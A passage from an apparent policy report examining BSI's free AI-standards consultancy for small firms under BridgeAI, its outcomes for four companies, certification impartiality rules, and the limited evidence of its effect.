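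The full standard is probably too much for the firm with the filing tool unless a client asks for it. A short risk register, a check on every surveyor's report and a test on old documents would provide most of the protection for people on site. A company that sells AI has a stronger case for adopting the full standard because it can spread the cost across many customers.

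## How far did BSI's help take firms towards independent assurance?

A founder who had passed BSI's courses knew what ISO/IEC 42001 required, but not necessarily how far their firm fell short of it. In 2025 BSI offered free consultancy to help firms find out. They could ask about ISO/IEC 42001 or the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001.

### Three free days

Firms could register their interest from 28 April to 30 June 2025. According to Innovate UK's *Improving digital trust*, the offer was open to SMEs that worked in BridgeAI's four sectors, were developing or adopting AI, and wanted to adopt one of the two standards. Firms that BSI had already certified to those standards could not apply.

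Successful applicants received a questionnaire about their problems and opportunities. BSI's consultants then had three days to carry out a high-level gap analysis, recommend ways to close the gaps and plan the improvements. A notice on Northern Ireland's official business site, *Free help with AI standards for small businesses* (2025), offered "up to three days", so some firms may have had less.

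By the end of 2025, 20 SMEs had received the consultancy, according to Innovate UK. If each had the full three days, BSI provided 60 consultant-days. Innovate UK hasn't said how many firms applied, so it is unclear whether BSI chose the 20 from many applicants or accepted nearly everyone.

The company that sells hard-hat detection software, the example used earlier, could learn a lot in three days. A consultant might find that its developers test each new version on old footage but keep no record of the results, and that nobody has considered how a building site might misuse the footage to watch individual workers. The company would then have a list of such gaps and an order for tackling them, but it would still have to fix them.

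### What four firms did with it

Innovate UK published accounts from four of the firms, and only EYYA's clearly describes consultancy on ISO/IEC 42001. The company makes a camera system that detects dirt, scratches and graffiti on passing trains, and is piloting it at a London depot. BSI's consultants compared how EYYA managed AI with the standard. EYYA learned what it would have to do to comply, and its chief executive, Niazy Kioufi, said the advice had persuaded him that ISO/IEC 42001 was "the right path for us to take". He expected certification to give the company credibility with clients.

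The clearest improvement in EYYA's product came from another part of BridgeAI. EYYA's early models detected graffiti well but were much worse at detecting scratches, because the training data was unbalanced. Diwei Zhou of Loughborough University, EYYA's scientific adviser under the Turing's scheme, suggested generating artificial images of scratches and using separate models for scratches and graffiti. EYYA adopted many of Zhou's suggestions and said its models had improved significantly.

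Eluxevo reported the most practical changes from BSI's help. It is developing an AI system that heats and lights only the parts of a home that need it. After taking the AI Management Practitioner course, the team had a one-day workshop and a gap analysis on ISO/IEC 27001, and discovered security risks in its research. It now reviews its practices every week, and is checking what information it holds and who can see it. Innovate UK says Eluxevo is working towards "accreditation" to both standards, but it must mean certification, since UKAS accredits the bodies that certify firms.

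Hoppa, whose software sorts and catalogues documents for the built environment, had been considering ISO/IEC 27001 certification but was unsure how to proceed. BSI's consultant found many of the firm's security controls strong and advised it to identify and reduce risks more systematically. Hoppa plans to include responsibilities under the standard in future job roles, which could reassure a client about confidential drawings.

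Synoptix worked on its software engineering. Callum Cockburn, its technical innovation manager, said he and senior colleagues had explored with the consultant how to manage changes, versions, approvals and releases so that AI could fit into existing processes. Innovate UK doesn't name the standard, but judging by the subject it appears to be ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor would later ask for evidence such as a record of who approved each version of a model, but it isn't clear whether Synoptix has started keeping one.

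None of the four accounts mentions a certificate to either standard. They only cover the period to the end of 2025, eight months after registration opened, so a certificate would have been surprising.

### From a gap analysis to a certificate

After the consultant leaves, the hard-hat company has to build its management system and run it long enough to produce evidence, including an internal audit and a management review.

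The company is ready for a certification body only once it has done this. The body audits it in two stages. In the first, auditors examine the documents and decide whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and look at records to check whether people follow the documented procedures. NQA's *Management Systems Certification Guidelines* (2024) explains that the auditor presents any failures to meet the standard at a closing meeting and agrees a deadline for the company's response. The guidelines also describe a three-year cycle, with surveillance audits in the first and second years after certification.

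The auditors need to understand the company's technology as well as its paperwork. In July 2025, ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It requires the members of an audit team to have, between them, the skills to cover the client's type of AI and its purpose. For the hard-hat company, that would mean computer vision and probably construction safety. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

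Innovate UK does not estimate what all this would cost one of the 20 firms. The certifier's bill depends largely on the length of the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 has a compulsory annex on audit time, which should make it harder for certifiers to win customers by offering very short audits. For a small company, the staff time needed to build and run the management system may well cost more than the certifier's bill.

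### Why a consultant's approval is weaker evidence

Innovate UK says the consultancy gave Hoppa "external validation" of its controls and that this helps clients trust the firm. The consultant was an outsider and presumably knew the standard well, so a favourable opinion should carry some weight with clients, but much less than a certificate.

| | BridgeAI consultancy | Accredited certification |
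|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the firm improve | To decide whether the firm meets the standard |
| Depth | High-level review in up to three days | Two-stage audit of the system |
| Result | Recommendations and a plan | A certificate, or a refusal |
| Follow-up | None in the advertised offer | Yearly surveillance |
| Outside check on the people doing it | None from UKAS | UKAS assesses the certification body |

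The *Certification Business Policy* also commits BSI to a public directory where a certified firm's clients can check whether the firm's certificate is current, suspended or recently withdrawn. Hoppa's clients have no similar way to learn what the consultant examined, what gaps remained or whether Hoppa closed them.

Firms' own statements about standards can be even harder to interpret. BSI (2025) said when it announced its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 that 26% of business leaders in its October poll reported taking steps to align with the standard. That is slightly more than the 24% with an AI governance programme, which is largely what ISO/IEC 42001 describes, so some of the leaders who reported taking steps can't have made much progress.

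### Can one group advise and certify?

If BSI certified a management system that its own consultants had helped design, its auditors would have a reason to approve it, because a failure would reflect badly on their colleagues. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, has rules to prevent this. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces those rules along with the additions in ISO/IEC 42006.

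ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body, any other part of the same legal entity and any company it controls from offering management system consultancy. If a related body has advised a client, the recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the advice ends before certifying the client's system. The same safeguard applies to individual consultants who want to audit a former client. A certifier also may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper for firms that use a particular consultancy.

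ISO/IEC 42006 adds stricter rules on subject matter. A body that certifies a client to ISO/IEC 42001 may not advise that client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may teach public courses if they contain only generic, publicly available information. BridgeAI's courses were open to SMEs across four sectors, so they are probably allowed, but three days of tailored advice clearly are not.

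BSI keeps consultancy and certification in separate companies. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) names BSI Assurance UK Ltd as the certifier. The BridgeAI consultants came from BSI's Digital Trust unit, whose *Terms of Business* refer to BSI Professional Services (UK) Limited. Separate companies would not be enough without a waiting period, and BSI applies one without exception. Clients who have had management system consultancy from any company in the group cannot use BSI's certification services for two years.

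BSI also says its consultants will not advise on a management system that BSI currently certifies, so firms with BSI certificates to the two standards couldn't apply for the free days.

As a result, none of the 20 firms should be able to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from BSI before 2027. This includes Eluxevo, even though its advice was about information security. BSI was the first body that UKAS accredited to certify firms to ISO/IEC 42001, but the firms it advised most closely have to use another certification body or wait.

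Firms can now seek certification from bodies other than BSI. When the free consultancy was on offer, UKAS had not accredited anyone for ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2025, UKAS listed seven certification bodies, including BSI, that were close to completing its pilot, and said 12 more were progressing their applications. BSI announced on 17 November that it had gained accreditation from UKAS and the Dutch body RvA. LRQA has since gained UKAS accreditation too, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). A firm that takes BSI's plan to one of these competitors avoids most of the conflict of interest, since the auditors have no stake in BSI's advice.

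The safeguards still have gaps. The two-year wait in ISO/IEC 17021-1 is a recognised remedy but may not be the only acceptable one. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, allowed "a similar mitigation" instead in *Question 33.1 Impartiality* (2017), an answer about auditors who run their own consultancies. BSI's own rule has no such exception, but after two years BSI could audit a system that still follows a plan from BSI's consultants.

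A more important gap is that the rules protect the decision to certify but not a firm's earlier decision to seek certification, in which BSI has a commercial interest. UKAS's accreditation of BSI as a certifier does not cover advice from BSI's consultants on whether a firm needs the standard. BridgeAI could have reduced the problem by having someone with nothing to sell ask each applicant whether a short risk register and a test of its AI would be enough.

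### How the consultancy compares with the government's plans

BridgeAI's consultancy prepared firms for scrutiny, while the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, dealt with how customers could judge the quality of the firms that assess AI. The government estimated that 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024, and admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear.

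To raise the quality of assurance, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, such as bias audits, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with the professionals and judged the market "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of the other two options. A consortium would begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of what information assessors need from their clients.

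This did not mean the government opposed certifying companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It mentioned UKAS's pilot as one of the first steps towards accreditation, and thought accredited management system certification might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term. But some of its doubts about certifying processes also apply to small AI companies. Certification can be slow and expensive. It can also give the false impression that experts agree on good practice, and make it harder for a firm to change its methods as practice improves.

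The roadmap also describes BSI's algorithm auditing and dataset testing, in which BSI examines an AI system's algorithms, models and data to verify that the system performs as intended. This comes closer to what a buyer of AI may want to know. For EYYA, it could mean measuring how many scratches the cameras miss. The BridgeAI consultancy covered only management systems, so a firm could finish all three days without anyone outside the firm having tested its product.

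Neither scheme was designed to pay for a small firm's certification audit. The government set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, mainly to deal with the risks of highly capable AI. Demand for assurance evidence may be growing anyway. The technology trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors are asking for such evidence and that buyers are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. Many of techUK's members would gain from this trend, but if techUK is right, more small firms will have a commercial reason to go on from the consultancy to independent assurance.

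### How good is the evidence that it worked?

Nearly everything known about the consultancy's effects comes from Innovate UK's third-year review, written by Digital Catapult, another delivery partner. The review is a reasonable source for how many firms took part, but a weak one for what difference the support made, because Innovate UK and its partners had an interest in showing success and chose which firms to quote.

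The review gives fewer results for BSI's work than for some of the other support. It reports that 69% of SMEs with a Turing adviser made measurable technical or organisational progress, and that 60–70% of firms with Hartree Centre vouchers saw lower costs, higher productivity or better efficiency. These figures have weaknesses too, as they seem to rest on firms' own accounts. The review gives only the number of firms that received the standards consultancy, not how many closed their gaps, applied for certification or won a customer.

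There is also no comparison group. The 20 firms had volunteered for advice on standards, so they were probably keener on good management than most and might have improved without the advice. Hoppa was already considering certification. Eluxevo had also received Hartree vouchers and training, and EYYA had its Turing adviser, so it is hard to credit any one service with their progress.

Twenty firms are at most 0.4% of the more than 5,000 organisations that BridgeAI supported, so very few got individual advice from BSI on preparing for an independent audit. Even if all twenty benefited, the direct effect on the programme was small. But many of the other organisations had no use for a management system standard, so the share understates how well BSI reached the firms that did.

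An outside evaluation of BridgeAI could settle some of this, but none appears to have been published. UKRI has commissioned an evaluation of the whole Technology Missions Fund, which paid for part of the programme. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of public contracts, records that RSM UK Consulting won the work for up to £240,835, under a contract that runs until 31 March 2027. UKRI says the fund is worth £320 million and also covers engineering biology, future telecommunications and quantum technologies. An evaluation that broad is unlikely to cover 60 days of consultancy in much detail.

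Smaller schemes have had their own evaluations. OXIL assessed the AI Standards Hub's six-month pilot, and Ipsos is studying a government fund that helped SMEs in professional and business services pay for AI training. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) reports first-phase findings, including a baseline for measuring later changes. BSI's questionnaires and gap analyses could serve as a baseline for the 20 BridgeAI firms. Innovate UK could then ask each firm which gaps it has closed and whether an accredited body has certified it, and ask the same questions of firms that applied but weren't chosen.
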